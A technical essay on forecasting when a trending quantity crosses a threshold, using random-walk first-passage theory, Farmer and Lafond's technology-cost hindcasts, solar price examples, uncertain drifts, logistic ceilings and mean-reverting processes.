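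An error of 47 years either way cannot be taken literally, since it would put some crossings in the past. The approximation fails because the date depends on the reciprocal of the drift. In the slow case, the drift estimate and its standard error are both 0.25. Raising the drift by one standard error moves the trend-line date from year 40 to year 20, but lowering it by the same amount makes the trend line flat, so it never reaches the threshold. In the fast case, the same changes move the date from year 10 to year 8 or year 13. Uncertainty about the drift therefore delays late crossings more than it advances early ones, which also makes the tail of the crossing time heavy, as the next section shows.

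### Six thousand hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the error formula on past data because real costs may not follow a random walk with constant drift. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including chemicals, electronics, energy sources, household appliances and food. Most of the records came from a Santa Fe Institute database. Many had only 15 or 20 data points. They kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

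They then made hindcasts. For each technology, they chose a past year, estimated the drift and volatility from the five yearly changes leading up to it, and forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this for each following year, producing 6,391 forecasts in all. Five changes are very few, but a short window leaves more years to forecast, and they wanted to test whether the formula predicts the size of the errors.

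The cost of a transistor fell by about 40 percent a year and the cost of milk by about 2 percent. To pool forecast errors from such different technologies, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's volatility, as estimated at the time of the forecast. After a further correction for the horizon, all the errors should follow a single Student's $t$ distribution. Its tails are thicker than the normal's because a volatility estimated from five changes is unreliable.

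The errors grew with the horizon roughly as $\tau + \tau^2/m$, as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent yearly changes would produce. Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that shocks spill over. In their extended model, a shock of size $v$ in one year adds a further $\theta v$ in the next. A value of $\theta = 0.63$ reproduces the errors across nearly the whole range of horizons. A shock then has a total effect of 1.63 times its initial size, and the long-run variance is larger than the yearly changes suggest by a factor of

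$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2} \approx 1.9.$$

Merton's formula assumes independent changes, so the same spillover affects it too. In the running example, the standard error after 16 years of data rises from 0.25 to 0.34. The fast drift is then about three standard errors from zero, and the slow drift about three quarters of a standard error.

The value of 0.63 is open to some doubt. Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the errors, so the match in average size is not independent confirmation, although a single number had to fit twenty horizons at once. When they estimated $\theta$ directly from each technology's record, the average was only about 0.25. Many of the data are yearly averages, and averaging a random walk over each year is enough to produce a $\theta$ of 0.27, so averaging could account for much of the 0.25. The errors are inconsistent with a value that low, so the rest of the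 0.63 may reflect something else, such as drifts that change over time. Farmer and Lafond accept that a single value for all technologies is probably wrong.

Other results suggest that the drifts do not change very quickly. Lengthening the estimation window from 4 years to 16 made the forecasts more accurate, by about as much as a constant drift would imply. If the drift had changed often, old data would have been misleading and the longer windows should have produced worse forecasts. The records also contain several clear breaks in trend, and the error statistics include any errors they caused.

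At horizons of up to 11 years, the forecasts showed no significant bias. Beyond that, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast. Few of the records are long enough to test such horizons, so this pattern could be specific to a few technologies. If it is general, thresholds forecast to be crossed more than a decade ahead will tend to be crossed later than predicted.

### When will solar undercut a rival?

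Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They used 33 years of price changes and worked in natural logarithms instead of doublings. They estimated a drift of −0.10 a year, which halves the price about every seven years, and a volatility of 0.15. This estimate of the drift is 3.8 standard errors from zero by Merton's formula, or 2.8 after allowing for spillover.

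Extending the trend for 17 years gives a median price of $0.82 \times e^{-1.7}$, or about 15 cents, in 2030. For the price to be as high in 2030 as in 2013, the log price would have to be 1.7 above the trend line. How likely that is depends on which sources of error the forecaster counts.

| Sources of error included | Standard deviation of log price in 2030 | Chance that the price is at or above its 2013 level |
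|---|---|---|
| Future fluctuations only | 0.62 | 0.3% |
| Also the error in the drift | 0.76 | 1.3% |
| Also the spillover of shocks | 1.03 | 5% |

The last row is Farmer and Lafond's forecast. A forecaster who treated the estimated drift as exact and the yearly changes as independent would have put the risk more than ten times lower. Even with all 33 years of data, the 95 percent interval for 2030 runs from about 2 cents to $1.13.

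Farmer and Lafond then imagine a rival technology that costs one third as much as solar in 2013 and whose price has no trend. Solar has to fall by a factor of three, or $\ln 3 = 1.10$ on the logarithmic scale, which takes 11 years at the estimated drift. The trend lines cross in 2024. For any given year, the probability that solar is cheaper is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.10\,\tau - 1.10}{s(\tau)}\right),$$

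where $s(\tau)$ is the standard deviation of the forecast difference between the two log prices. The formula gives the following results for a rival whose price never moves and for one whose price is as volatile as solar's.

| Year | Chance that solar is cheaper than a rival with a fixed price | Chance that solar is cheaper than an equally volatile rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 50% | 50% |
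| 2030 | 72% | 66% |
| 2043 | 89% | 81% |

The rival's volatility does not change the year in which the odds become even, but it flattens the curve before and after that year. Against the fixed price, the probability levels off at 99.7 percent because there is a small chance that the estimated drift has the wrong sign.

For the fixed price, the standard deviation of the log price in 2024 is 0.77. Dividing this by the drift of 0.10 a year gives an error of nearly eight years in the crossing date. So even though the trend has a strong statistical record and the threshold is only 11 years away, the forecast crossing date is 2024 plus or minus eight years.

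These probabilities concern the price on a given date, and the first crossing tends to come earlier. Averaging the first-passage formula of the previous section over the possible drifts, with the volatility raised to allow for spillover, gives a 60 percent chance of a first crossing by 2024. The chance is 10 percent by 2017, 50 percent by 2022 and 90 percent by about 2037, so the range extends about three times as far after the median as before it.

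Solar costs have since fallen faster than the trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates a drift of −0.121 from a longer record of 41 yearly module prices. The difference from −0.10 is smaller than the standard error of the earlier estimate, but it shortens the time needed for a threefold fall from 11 years to 9. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that solar costs fell by 15 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, which would produce a threefold fall in just under seven years. That figure covers whole solar power systems, including installation, and its period begins three years before the forecast, so it is only an indirect check. Over a decade, a decline of 15 percent a year would put costs about 0.6 below the original trend line, and the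 method's standard deviation at ten years is about 0.7. Such a decline is therefore not unusual under the forecast, although it would bring the crossing forward by four years.

The main alternative to extending the past trend is to model the energy system and the economy together. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections of solar system costs for the same decade, from nine teams that do this. The average projected decline was 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. Extending the past trend would have been closer to the outcome than any of them. The modellers did not intend these projections as forecasts, but governments use such models to plan.

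A forecast of when module prices will cross a threshold can be right even if solar power is not yet cheap by then. As Farmer and Lafond stress, the cost of solar electricity also includes installation, interest and eventually storage, and some of these costs fall more slowly than module prices.

### The trends that the test left out

The most serious objection to the hindcasts is that Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies. They dropped any technology whose average yearly improvement was not significantly greater than zero at the 10 percent level. These included crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity had risen by about 14 percent a year in their data.

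This selection used the whole of each record, including the years that the hindcasts then "forecast". A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled or became more expensive could fail the test because of those later years, and its bad forecasts would then be left out of the results. Someone making a forecast at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. The hindcasts therefore measure how large the errors are for technologies that improved over their records as a whole, but not how often a technology that has improved so far will keep improving. A claim that a threshold will "eventually" be crossed depends on how often that happens.

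Failing the test does not prove that a technology has no drift. Corn prices fell by about 2 percent a year over 34 years, with a volatility of 0.17, so the estimated drift is less than one standard error from zero. If that is the true drift, it would take almost 300 years of prices for the estimate to be two standard errors from zero. With a 16-year record, the slow drift in the running example would fail Farmer and Lafond's test about six times in ten, even though the model implies that a process with that drift will cross every threshold.

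The technologies that passed are therefore mostly ones whose trends are easy to see. Farmer and Lafond find that volatility rises with the rate of improvement, and their fitted line gives a volatility of about 0.10 for a technology that improves by 10 percent a year. The ratio of volatility to drift is then about 1, as for the fast drift in the running example. The ratio is 4 for the slow drift, so good results on the 53 technologies are weak evidence about trends that noisy.

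Farmer and Lafond can reply that they set out to study improving technologies, and that most of the 53 passed easily, with results that would have less than a 1 percent chance of occurring without drift, so few of those are likely to have passed by luck. They also repeated the analysis many times with a random half of the technologies removed, and the errors grew with the horizon in the same way. But they drew each half from the 53 that had already passed, so this check cannot show how removing the other 13 affected the results. A better test would select technologies using only the data available at each forecast date and keep the ones that later stopped improving.

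The original list of 66 was not a random sample either. It came from a search of published cost records, and researchers are more likely to publish a cost curve that slopes downwards. Lafond and colleagues, who use almost the same data, warn that the sample is strongly biased. In the sample, 80 percent of technologies were improving significantly, but Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. If they are right, a forecaster who knows only that a technology's cost has fallen for a few years should give considerable weight to the possibility that the fall was luck.

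Improvement can also stop for physical or economic reasons. Farmer and Lafond mention that the cost of building coal plants fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. The error formula has no term for such a change. Fitting a larger $\theta$ allows for it only on average, across technologies that mostly kept improving.

### Later tests

Lafond and colleagues repeated the exercise with a different model, the experience curve, which relates a product's cost to the total amount ever produced. It typically implies that each doubling of that total lowers the cost by a fixed percentage, which they estimate at 23 percent for solar modules. They tested it on 51 of the same 53 technologies and found that the forecasts were about as accurate as those based on time alone.

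The two methods agree because cumulative production usually grows smoothly. It is a running total, so one bad year for sales barely affects its growth. If production and its running total both grow exponentially at a steady rate, a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production is also a fixed percentage fall per year, so the two methods are hard to tell apart from the data. The test also favored experience curves because it used the true future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

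The crossing date depends heavily on that guess. If the price of solar modules falls 23 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, a threefold fall takes a little over four doublings. That takes about 9 years if production keeps growing at its past rate, and 18 if it grows at half that rate. Under the time-based model, the crossing date would be the same in both cases. We can't tell from the past record which model is right, because production grew at a fairly steady rate throughout it.

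Lafond and colleagues also estimated a smaller spillover than the 0.63 that Farmer and Lafond had fitted to the forecast errors. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave 0.19 for experience curves and 0.23 for the time-based model. With 0.23, the chance that solar modules cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 falls from 5 percent to 3 percent. Fitting the spillover to the errors of the experience curves suggested a value of around 0.4, but this changed with the length of the record and the forecast horizon, which Lafond and colleagues take as a sign that the model is not quite right. The width of the forecast interval is therefore uncertain, even after thousands of hindcasts.

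Way and colleagues applied the experience-curve method to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, which split water to make hydrogen. In hindcasts for the first three, most later costs fell inside the 95 percent intervals. The forecasts for electrolyzers were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, but the intervals were wide enough to reflect this. These hindcasts also used the true later production. Way and colleagues chose the four technologies partly because they had strong and well-documented records of progress, so the results are open to the same objection as the original test.

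Their forecasts remain wide despite the longer records. In a scenario where the world replaces fossil fuels quickly, the 95 percent interval for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 runs from about 2 to 40 dollars per megawatt-hour. At a drift of −0.10 a year, a cost would take 30 years to fall from the top of that range to the bottom.

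## Where do heavy tails come from?

When the drift is known and positive, the crossing time has an exponential tail. Apart from the power-law collapses described earlier, a heavy tail comes either from a drift of exactly zero or from a drift the forecaster doesn't know and that could be close to zero. The second is more common, because a short record often leaves drifts near zero plausible.

### A drift of zero

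By the reflection principle, the probability that a driftless process has still not crossed at a late date $t$ is about

$$P(T>t) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}.$$

With zero drift, the crossing time follows the Lévy distribution. In the running example (a threshold 10 doublings away and a volatility of 1), the probability that the threshold is still uncrossed after $t$ years is about $8/\sqrt{t}$ for large $t$. The most likely crossing date is year 33, but the 90 percent quantile is about year 6,300 and the 99 percent quantile is about year 640,000.

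The probability falls slowly because a path that has not crossed after a long time $t$ is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{t}$ below the threshold, and climbing that far by chance takes a further time comparable to $t$. The remaining wait therefore tends to grow with the time already waited. A positive drift prevents this by moving paths toward the threshold at a steady average rate.

*Fluctuations of Discrete-Time Random Walks* (2026) extends the tail result for driftless walks to those whose step distribution changes over time, as long as the rescaled walk converges to Brownian motion.

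The total shortfall during the wait can have a heavier tail than the wait itself. *Statistics of first-passage Brownian functionals* (Majumdar and Meerson, 2019) studies quantities that accumulate until the crossing, such as the area $A$ between the path and the threshold. Without drift, the density of $A$ falls as $A^{-4/3}$, more slowly than the $t^{-3/2}$ of the crossing time. Even with a known drift towards the threshold, the density of $A$ falls roughly as $e^{-c\sqrt{A}}$ for some constant $c > 0$, which is slower than any exponential. If each year's loss is proportional to the remaining gap, the total loss can have a heavy tail even when the crossing time does not.

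### An uncertain drift

Suppose a 16-year record gives an estimated drift of 0.25 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.25. To turn this estimate into probabilities for the true drift, a forecaster needs a **prior**, a distribution for the drift before seeing the record. If the prior treats all drifts as equally plausible, the distribution after seeing the record is normal with mean 0.25, standard deviation 0.25 and density $p(\mu)$.

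Start without any fluctuations. A quantity with drift $\mu>0$ then crosses exactly at $T=a/\mu$, and it crosses after time $t$ only if its drift is below $a/t$. When $t$ is large, this is a narrow range of drifts next to zero, over which the density hardly changes. The probability of a crossing that comes after $t$ is therefore

$$P(t<T<\infty)=P\left(0<\mu<\frac{a}{t}\right)\approx \frac{p(0)\,a}{t}.$$

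If $p(0)$ is positive, this tail falls as $1/t$. The mean crossing time is infinite even if the forecaster knows that the drift is positive, because the average of $a/\mu$ is $a$ times the integral of $p(\mu)/\mu$, which diverges at zero. This case has no random fluctuations, so the heavy tail comes entirely from not knowing the drift.

Now add the fluctuations. For each drift, the crossing time has the inverse Gaussian density. Averaging it over the possible drifts gives

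$$f(t)=\int p(\mu)\,\frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\exp\left(-\frac{(a-\mu t)^2}{2\sigma^2t}\right)d\mu.$$

At a fixed $t$, the exponential is a bell curve in $\mu$, centred on $a/t$ with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{t}$. At late dates, the curve is narrow and centred near zero, so $p(\mu)$ is nearly equal to $p(0)$ wherever the curve is not negligible. The area under the curve is $\sigma\sqrt{2\pi/t}$, and multiplying the factors gives $f(t)\approx p(0)a/t^2$. Integrating from $t$ onwards gives $p(0)a/t$ again. *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate* (Aalen and Gjessing, 2001), which studies survival times as first-passage times, also finds that the density falls as $1/t^2$ when the drift is normally distributed.

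Fluctuations do change which drifts produce the late crossings. The bell curve's centre is much closer to zero than its width, so about half of it lies below zero. Positive drifts therefore supply only half of the very late crossings, and slightly negative drifts supply the rest. Given a positive drift, the constant is half what it would be without fluctuations:

$$P(T>t\mid \mu>0)\approx \frac{p(0)\,a}{2t\,P(\mu>0)}.$$

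The exponent is still 1 and the mean is still infinite. Fluctuations make many paths with a small positive drift cross the threshold earlier, but they also make some paths with a small negative drift cross it late.

In the running example, 0.99 percent of all histories cross after year 1,000, with or without fluctuations. With fluctuations, about 0.6 percentage points of that come from histories with positive drift and 0.4 from histories with negative drift.

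The same tail can appear whenever the conditions a forecaster considers plausible include some that make the crossing certain and some that don't. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, find it in a model of accelerating growth. The boundary between the two cases need not be at zero drift. *First-passage properties of the jump process with a drift. The general case* (2025) describes a process in which a steady drift competes with random jumps. The crossing is certain when the drift is above a critical value, but may never happen when the drift is below it.

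### The running example with an estimated drift

The drift is estimated at 0.25 ± 0.25, so zero is one standard error below the estimate, and there is a 15.9 percent chance that the true drift is negative. A process with negative drift can still reach the threshold through random fluctuations, with probability $e^{-2|\mu|a/\sigma^2}$. Averaged over the negative drifts, this probability is about one quarter.

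Aalen and Gjessing give the probability of not having crossed by any date. For an estimated drift $m$ with standard error $s$ and a volatility of 1, its limit at late dates is

$$P(T=\infty)=\Phi\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)-e^{2am+2a^2s^2}\,\Phi\left(-\frac{m+2as^2}{s}\right).$$

For 0.25 ± 0.25 this is $0.159-0.039$, or 11.9 percent. The table compares this forecast with two in which the drift is known.

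| Not yet crossed by | Known drift of 0.25 | Drift of 0.25 ± 0.25 | Known drift of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 20 | 81% | 72% | 97% |
| Year 40 | 38% | 43% | 89% |
| Year 100 | 3.2% | 23% | 68% |
| Year 200 | 0.07% | 17% | 52% |
| Year 1,000 | almost 0% | 13% | 25% |
| Ever | 0% | 12% | 0% |

At year 20, the forecast with an uncertain drift has more crossings than the forecast with a known drift of 0.25, because the true drift may be faster than the estimate. The medians are almost identical, at about 33 years. The two forecasts differ mainly at late dates. Among histories that have not crossed by year 100, the chance of crossing is about 4 percent a year if the drift is known to be 0.25, but only 0.5 percent a year if it is uncertain. Most histories with fast drifts have crossed by then, so the ones that remain mostly have slow or negative drifts.

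If the same record had given a drift estimate of 1 ± 0.25, the estimate would be four standard errors above zero. The chance of a negative drift would be about 3 in 100,000, and the chance of never crossing would be about 2 in 100,000. The middle 90 percent of crossings would fall between years 5 and 20, compared with years 6 to 16 if the drift were known, and about 1 history in 4,000 would not have crossed by year 100.

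### What an infinite mean implies

The mean is infinite for the fast estimate too, even given that the quantity crosses, because a normal distribution has a positive density at zero however far away its centre is. For the fast estimate, this has almost no effect over any realistic planning horizon. Suppose we stop the clock at some late date and record that date as the wait for every history that has not yet crossed. Each time we make the cut-off ten times later, the average recorded wait grows by about four and a half days for the fast estimate. For the slow estimate, it grows by about 25 years, even if we count only histories that eventually cross.

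The mean crossing time can be infinite even when a crossing is likely and the typical wait is short. With the slow estimate, the median date is year 33, or year 29 among histories that eventually cross. The probability of crossing is 88 percent, so every quantile below that is a finite date. The 80 percent quantile is about year 136, but the 90 percent quantile is infinite. Among histories that cross, the 90 percent quantile is year 126, compared with year 72 if the drift is known.

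Because the mean is infinite, the average of simulated crossing times is a poor summary. Suppose a planner simulates ten thousand histories, discards those that do not cross and averages the rest. The result will always be finite, but it will depend heavily on the few latest crossings and will tend to rise as the planner simulates more histories for longer. The expected cost of waiting can still be finite if costs have a limit, or if the planner discounts future costs at a constant rate.

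### When a prior can exclude drifts near zero

For a given positive drift $\mu$, the mean crossing time is $a/\mu$, with or without fluctuations. The overall mean is therefore finite only if the average of $1/\mu$ is finite. A positive minimum drift guarantees this and makes the tail exponential again, but the mean can be finite without one. For example, if the density of the drift is proportional to $\mu$ near zero, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, because the variance at a given drift is proportional to $1/\mu^3$.

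In the table below, the forecaster starts from 0.25 ± 0.25 and excludes all drifts below a chosen minimum. The last column gives the record length needed for an estimate equal to that minimum to be two standard errors above zero.

| Slowest drift allowed (doublings a year) | Mean crossing time | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 44 years | 1,600 years |
| 0.01 | 62 years | 40,000 years |
| 0.001 | 88 years | 4 million years |
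| Any positive drift | Infinite | No record is long enough |

The median stays between 26 and 28 years in all four cases. The mean doubles between the first and third rows because of assumptions about drifts too small to distinguish from zero with any available record. A mean of 62 years therefore mostly reflects the choice of minimum drift.

Assuming that the drift is positive doesn't guarantee a finite mean failure time when the drift is uncertain. *On competing risk and degradation processes* models wear as Brownian motion and requires a positive drift for any meaningful description, because a drift of zero would make the mean and variance of the failure time infinite. The mean is then finite for each possible drift, but its average over all positive drifts can still be infinite. The infinite mean and variance at zero drift also aren't evidence about how fast something wears out.

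A mechanism that keeps the process moving is a better reason to exclude slow drifts. Aalen and Gjessing distinguish "progressive" processes, which have a clear direction despite temporary reversals, from those without one. A disease that worsens once established is progressive. Marriages are not, because they can improve or deteriorate and no general mechanism moves them towards divorce. Wear in machines is usually progressive. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) gives each machine its own random rate of wear and models the fluctuations around it separately. The paper treats Brownian motion as acceptable even for wear that can never reverse, provided that the drift dominates the fluctuations.

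Knowing the direction of drift rules out negative values, but setting a minimum speed takes further evidence. Friction removes some material from a brake pad in daily use at every stop, and an engineer can measure how much. Someone forecasting the price of a technology rarely has a comparable measurement. Research and competition may push the price down, but they do not guarantee even a 1 percent fall each year.

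A forecaster can also base a prior on the record of similar quantities, if there are enough of them and the forecaster did not select them for their success. Even then, the data may reveal little about slow drifts. Aalen and Gjessing fitted a normally distributed drift to the survival times of 193 patients with throat cancer, treating death as a crossing. They estimated that about 8 percent of the patients had a drift away from death. But the estimated variance of the drift was 0.061 with a standard error of 0.080, so the data were also compatible with every patient having the same drift and the crossing time having an exponential tail.

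For trends with no such mechanism, I think slow drifts should have some probability, and it is safest to quote quantiles that depend little on how slow the drift could be.

### Three parts of the uncertainty about a date

Uncertainty about a crossing date comes from future fluctuations, ignorance of the drift, and the chance that no crossing happens. We cannot separate these by comparing variances here, because the total variance is infinite. So the table gives the dates by which 10, 50 and 80 percent of all histories have crossed, first with fluctuations alone, then with ignorance of the drift alone, and then with both.

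| Estimate and sources included | 10% | 50% | 80% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, fluctuations only | year 16 | year 33 | year 56 | 0% |
| 0.25 ± 0.25, ignorance of the drift only | year 18 | year 40 | year 253 | 16% |
| 0.25 ± 0.25, both | year 13 | year 33 | year 136 | 12% |
| 1, fluctuations only | year 6 | year 9.5 | year 12 | 0% |
| 1 ± 0.25, ignorance of the drift only | year 8 | year 10 | year 13 | 0.003% |
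| 1 ± 0.25, both | year 6 | year 9.5 | year 14 | 0.002% |

For the fast estimate, fluctuations and uncertainty about the drift matter about equally, and neither creates a serious chance that the threshold is never crossed. For the slow estimate, fluctuations account for most of the early crossings, while uncertainty about the drift accounts for the late ones and for all of the histories that never cross. Adding fluctuations to an uncertain drift brings the 80 percent date forward by more than a century, because they carry many histories with little or no drift across the threshold.

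A longer record reduces the uncertainty in the estimated drift but not the spread caused by future fluctuations. If 64 years of data gave the same estimate of 0.25, the standard error would fall to 0.125 and the chance of never crossing would fall from 12 percent to about 1 percent.

Medical statisticians call the third part, the share of patients who never experience an event, the "cure fraction". *Regression Analysis of Cure Rate Models with Competing Risks* (2024) attributes it to a fixed drift away from the threshold. In Gjessing's *invGauss*, a software library for fitting survival data, the drift varies between individuals, and some never cross because their drift points away from the threshold. Both use the drift to explain whether the event happens as well as when.

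Mixture cure models treat these as separate questions. As *Bayesian survival analysis with BUGS* (2020) explains, an "incidence" model gives the probability $\eta$ that an individual is immune, and a "latency" model gives the timing for everyone else. The probability of a crossing by time $t$ is then

$$P(T\le t)=(1-\eta)\,P(T\le t\mid \text{not immune}).$$

Lee and Whitmore describe a similar model in which some individuals never start to deteriorate and the rest deteriorate irreversibly. The distinction matters for a trend because a quantity can have a positive drift today and still be unable to reach the threshold, for instance if a physical limit lies below it. A longer record of steady growth makes the drift estimate more precise, but it may provide very little information about $\eta$ if the quantity has not yet come near the limit.

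## What can prevent the crossing altogether?

The proof that a crossing is certain assumed that the drift is the same at every date and level and that the process runs forever. Apart from having a negative drift, which an earlier section covered, a real trend can fail these assumptions because its drift fades, a ceiling lies below the threshold, some force pulls the quantity back towards a normal level, or the trend ends. Some of these make a crossing impossible or unlikely, while others leave it certain in theory but too far off for that certainty to be of practical use.

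### A drift that fades

Suppose that the fast drift of the running example, 1 doubling a year, halves every five years. The distance it will ever cover is

$$\int_0^\infty 2^{-t/5}\,dt = \frac{5}{\ln 2} \approx 7.2 \text{ doublings}.$$

The threshold is 10 doublings away, so without fluctuations the quantity stops 2.8 doublings short of it.

This result is sensitive to how fast the drift fades. If the drift halves every seven years, it adds up to 10.1 doublings in total, and the trend reaches the threshold in year 47. After ten years the two trend lines are only 0.9 doublings apart, while the fluctuations by then have a standard deviation of 3.2 doublings. A forecaster who knew that the drift was fading could therefore watch for a decade and still not know whether the trend would reach the threshold.

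If the fluctuations persist, they will eventually carry the quantity across anyway. Its level at any date is a driftless Brownian motion plus the drift's contribution so far, which is between 0 and 7.2 doublings. The quantity therefore crosses no earlier than the Brownian motion first reaches 2.8 and no later than it first reaches 10. The Brownian motion reaches both levels almost surely but with an infinite mean wait, so the same is true of the crossing. About half of all histories cross by year 30, but about a quarter have not crossed after 100 years, and 8 or 9 percent have not after 1,000.

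If the fluctuations fade too, the crossing is no longer certain. *First passage time statistics of Brownian motion with purely time dependent drift* (Molini, Talkner and colleagues, 2010) solves the case where the drift and the variance per year change in proportion, and applies the solution to the melting of mountain snow. The method replaces calendar time with a clock that slows down as the process does. On that clock, the drift and volatility are constant, so the usual formulas apply.

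If the drift and the variance both halve every five years, the clock advances only 7.2 years over all future time, so the entire future of the fading process is equivalent to the first 7.2 years of the fast example. The probability of a crossing in that period is 19 percent, so 81 percent of histories never cross the threshold.

A fading drift can still reach the threshold if the total distance it covers is unlimited. Without fluctuations, a drift of $1/\sqrt{1+t}$ doublings a year reaches it in 35 years, and a drift of $1/(1+t)$ takes 22,000 years. Molini and colleagues find that the crossing remains certain if the drift and variance both fall as a power of time slower than $1/t$. A past record can help identify a drift that has been fading for some time, but it contains no information about fading that has yet to start.

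### Ceilings

Many growing quantities have a limit. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a new product runs out of customers. The standard model is the logistic curve,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\left(1-\frac{y}{L}\right)y,$$

where $y$ is the quantity, $k$ is its initial growth rate and $L$ is the ceiling. When $y$ is much smaller than $L$, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth is almost exactly exponential. On a logarithmic scale, the bracket multiplies the drift. The drift is 99 percent of its initial value when the quantity is at 1 percent of the ceiling, 90 percent at a tenth of the ceiling, and 50 percent halfway up.

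In the running example, the threshold is 1,024 times the present level, and the fast drift with no fluctuations reaches it in year 10. A ceiling at 2,048 times the present level delays the crossing to year 11, a ceiling at 1,100 times delays it to year 14, and a ceiling at 1,000 times prevents it. All three ceilings reduce today's drift by 0.1 percent or less, so their effects on the present trend are indistinguishable.

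Waiting for the growth to slow doesn't help much. At a tenth of the ceiling, the fast drift has fallen by 0.1 doublings a year. With a volatility of 1, the fall would be two standard errors from zero only after 400 years of data at that drift, but the quantity climbs from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it in about three years.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show how hard it is to infer a ceiling from early data. (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic.) In one example, growth is exactly exponential until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Two such curves that differ only in their ceilings are identical until the lower one reaches its halfway point, so even unlimited, error-free data from before that point could not distinguish them. In another example, two simulated epidemics with different immunity levels and incubation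 periods produce the same case counts for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

Three exact measurements are enough to determine a curve that is known to be logistic. Real measurements contain errors, so Sandberg and colleagues tested how well a forecaster could estimate the curve's ceiling from five noisy ones. In each of 500 trials, the true ceiling was 1, the last measurement came when the curve had reached about 27 percent of it, and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.05. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known, but they warn that the estimate from any single trial is far more uncertain than these averages.

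These averages make the task look easier than it is. Before seeing any data, the simulated forecaster treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely. The average of that prior is 1, the true ceiling, so estimates close to 1 could come from the prior as much as from the data. A forecaster facing a real trend rarely knows the ceiling to within a factor of two. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) also fits logistic curves to data from the early and middle stages of growth. These data determine the growth rate and the starting level, but the confidence region for the ceiling is extremely wide.

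Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, explains that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that larger errors in the data worsen this bias. Sandberg and colleagues find that early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. Someone who trusted such estimates would conclude at almost every stage of the growth that a threshold 10 doublings away was out of reach.

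Forecasts of "peak oil" show the same bias. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues plot the many forecasts of an imminent peak that followed, while production kept rising. They also cite a paper from July 2020 that predicted a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, when there had been at least ten times as many by the time they wrote.

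Growth can slow down without approaching a ceiling. *Predictability* (2020) models an epidemic under confinement measures and finds that growth can slow and then become exponential again at a different rate. A forecaster who mistook this slowdown for the approach to a ceiling would expect the epidemic to end when exponential growth was about to resume.

Sandberg and colleagues recommend learning about the ceiling from evidence other than the growth curve. For example, the size of the population limits how many people a disease can infect. They mention a rule of thumb that logistic forecasts become reliable once the quantity passes a third of its ceiling, but using it requires already knowing the ceiling. Even then, the rule would cover only the last 1.6 doublings before the ceiling.

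### A pull back towards normal

Some quantities fluctuate around a normal level, and the further they stray from it, the harder something pulls them back. The usual model is the **Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process**. Measured from the normal level, it follows

$$dX_t = -\theta X_t\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t,$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the pull. The process settles into fluctuations around zero with a standard deviation of $s = \sigma/\sqrt{2\theta}$. With a volatility of 1 and a pull of 0.5 a year, $s$ is 1 doubling, and the pull alone would halve any departure from normal in 1.4 years.

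This process still crosses every threshold almost surely. Its starting point has little effect after a few years, and it has a new chance to cross in each later stretch of several years. That chance may be tiny, but it does not shrink towards zero, so the probability that the process has still not crossed falls towards zero as time passes.

The chance falls very quickly with the height of the threshold. An earlier section found that a process with a constant downward drift $-|\mu|$ climbs a distance $a$ with probability $e^{-2|\mu|a/\sigma^2}$. Here the downward drift at height $x$ is $\theta x$, so climbing a small further distance $dx$ contributes a factor of $e^{-2\theta x\,dx/\sigma^2}$. Multiplying these factors from 0 up to $a$ gives

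$$\exp\left(-\int_0^a \frac{2\theta x}{\sigma^2}\,dx\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{\theta a^2}{\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{a^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The height is squared because, with a higher threshold, the process has farther to climb and is pulled back more strongly near the top. *Long-time dynamics of stochastic differential equations* (2021) derives the same exponent by finding the most likely path to the threshold.

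The expected wait is roughly the inverse of this small number. Giorgini, Moon and Wettlaufer (2020), in *Analytical Survival Analysis of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, give it for a process that starts at its normal level and a distant threshold. In the notation used here, it is

$$E[T] \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{\theta}\,\frac{s}{a}\,\exp\left(\frac{a^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

The approximation is slightly low for nearer thresholds. With a volatility of 1 and a pull of 0.5 a year, the exact means are:

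| Threshold above the normal level | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 170 years |
| 4 doublings | 4,000 years |
| 5 doublings | 280,000 years |
| 10 doublings | $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ years |

The last wait is more than a hundred billion times the age of the universe, so a finite mean does not mean that a crossing will come soon. Without the pull, half of all histories would cross within about 220 years, even though the mean would be infinite.

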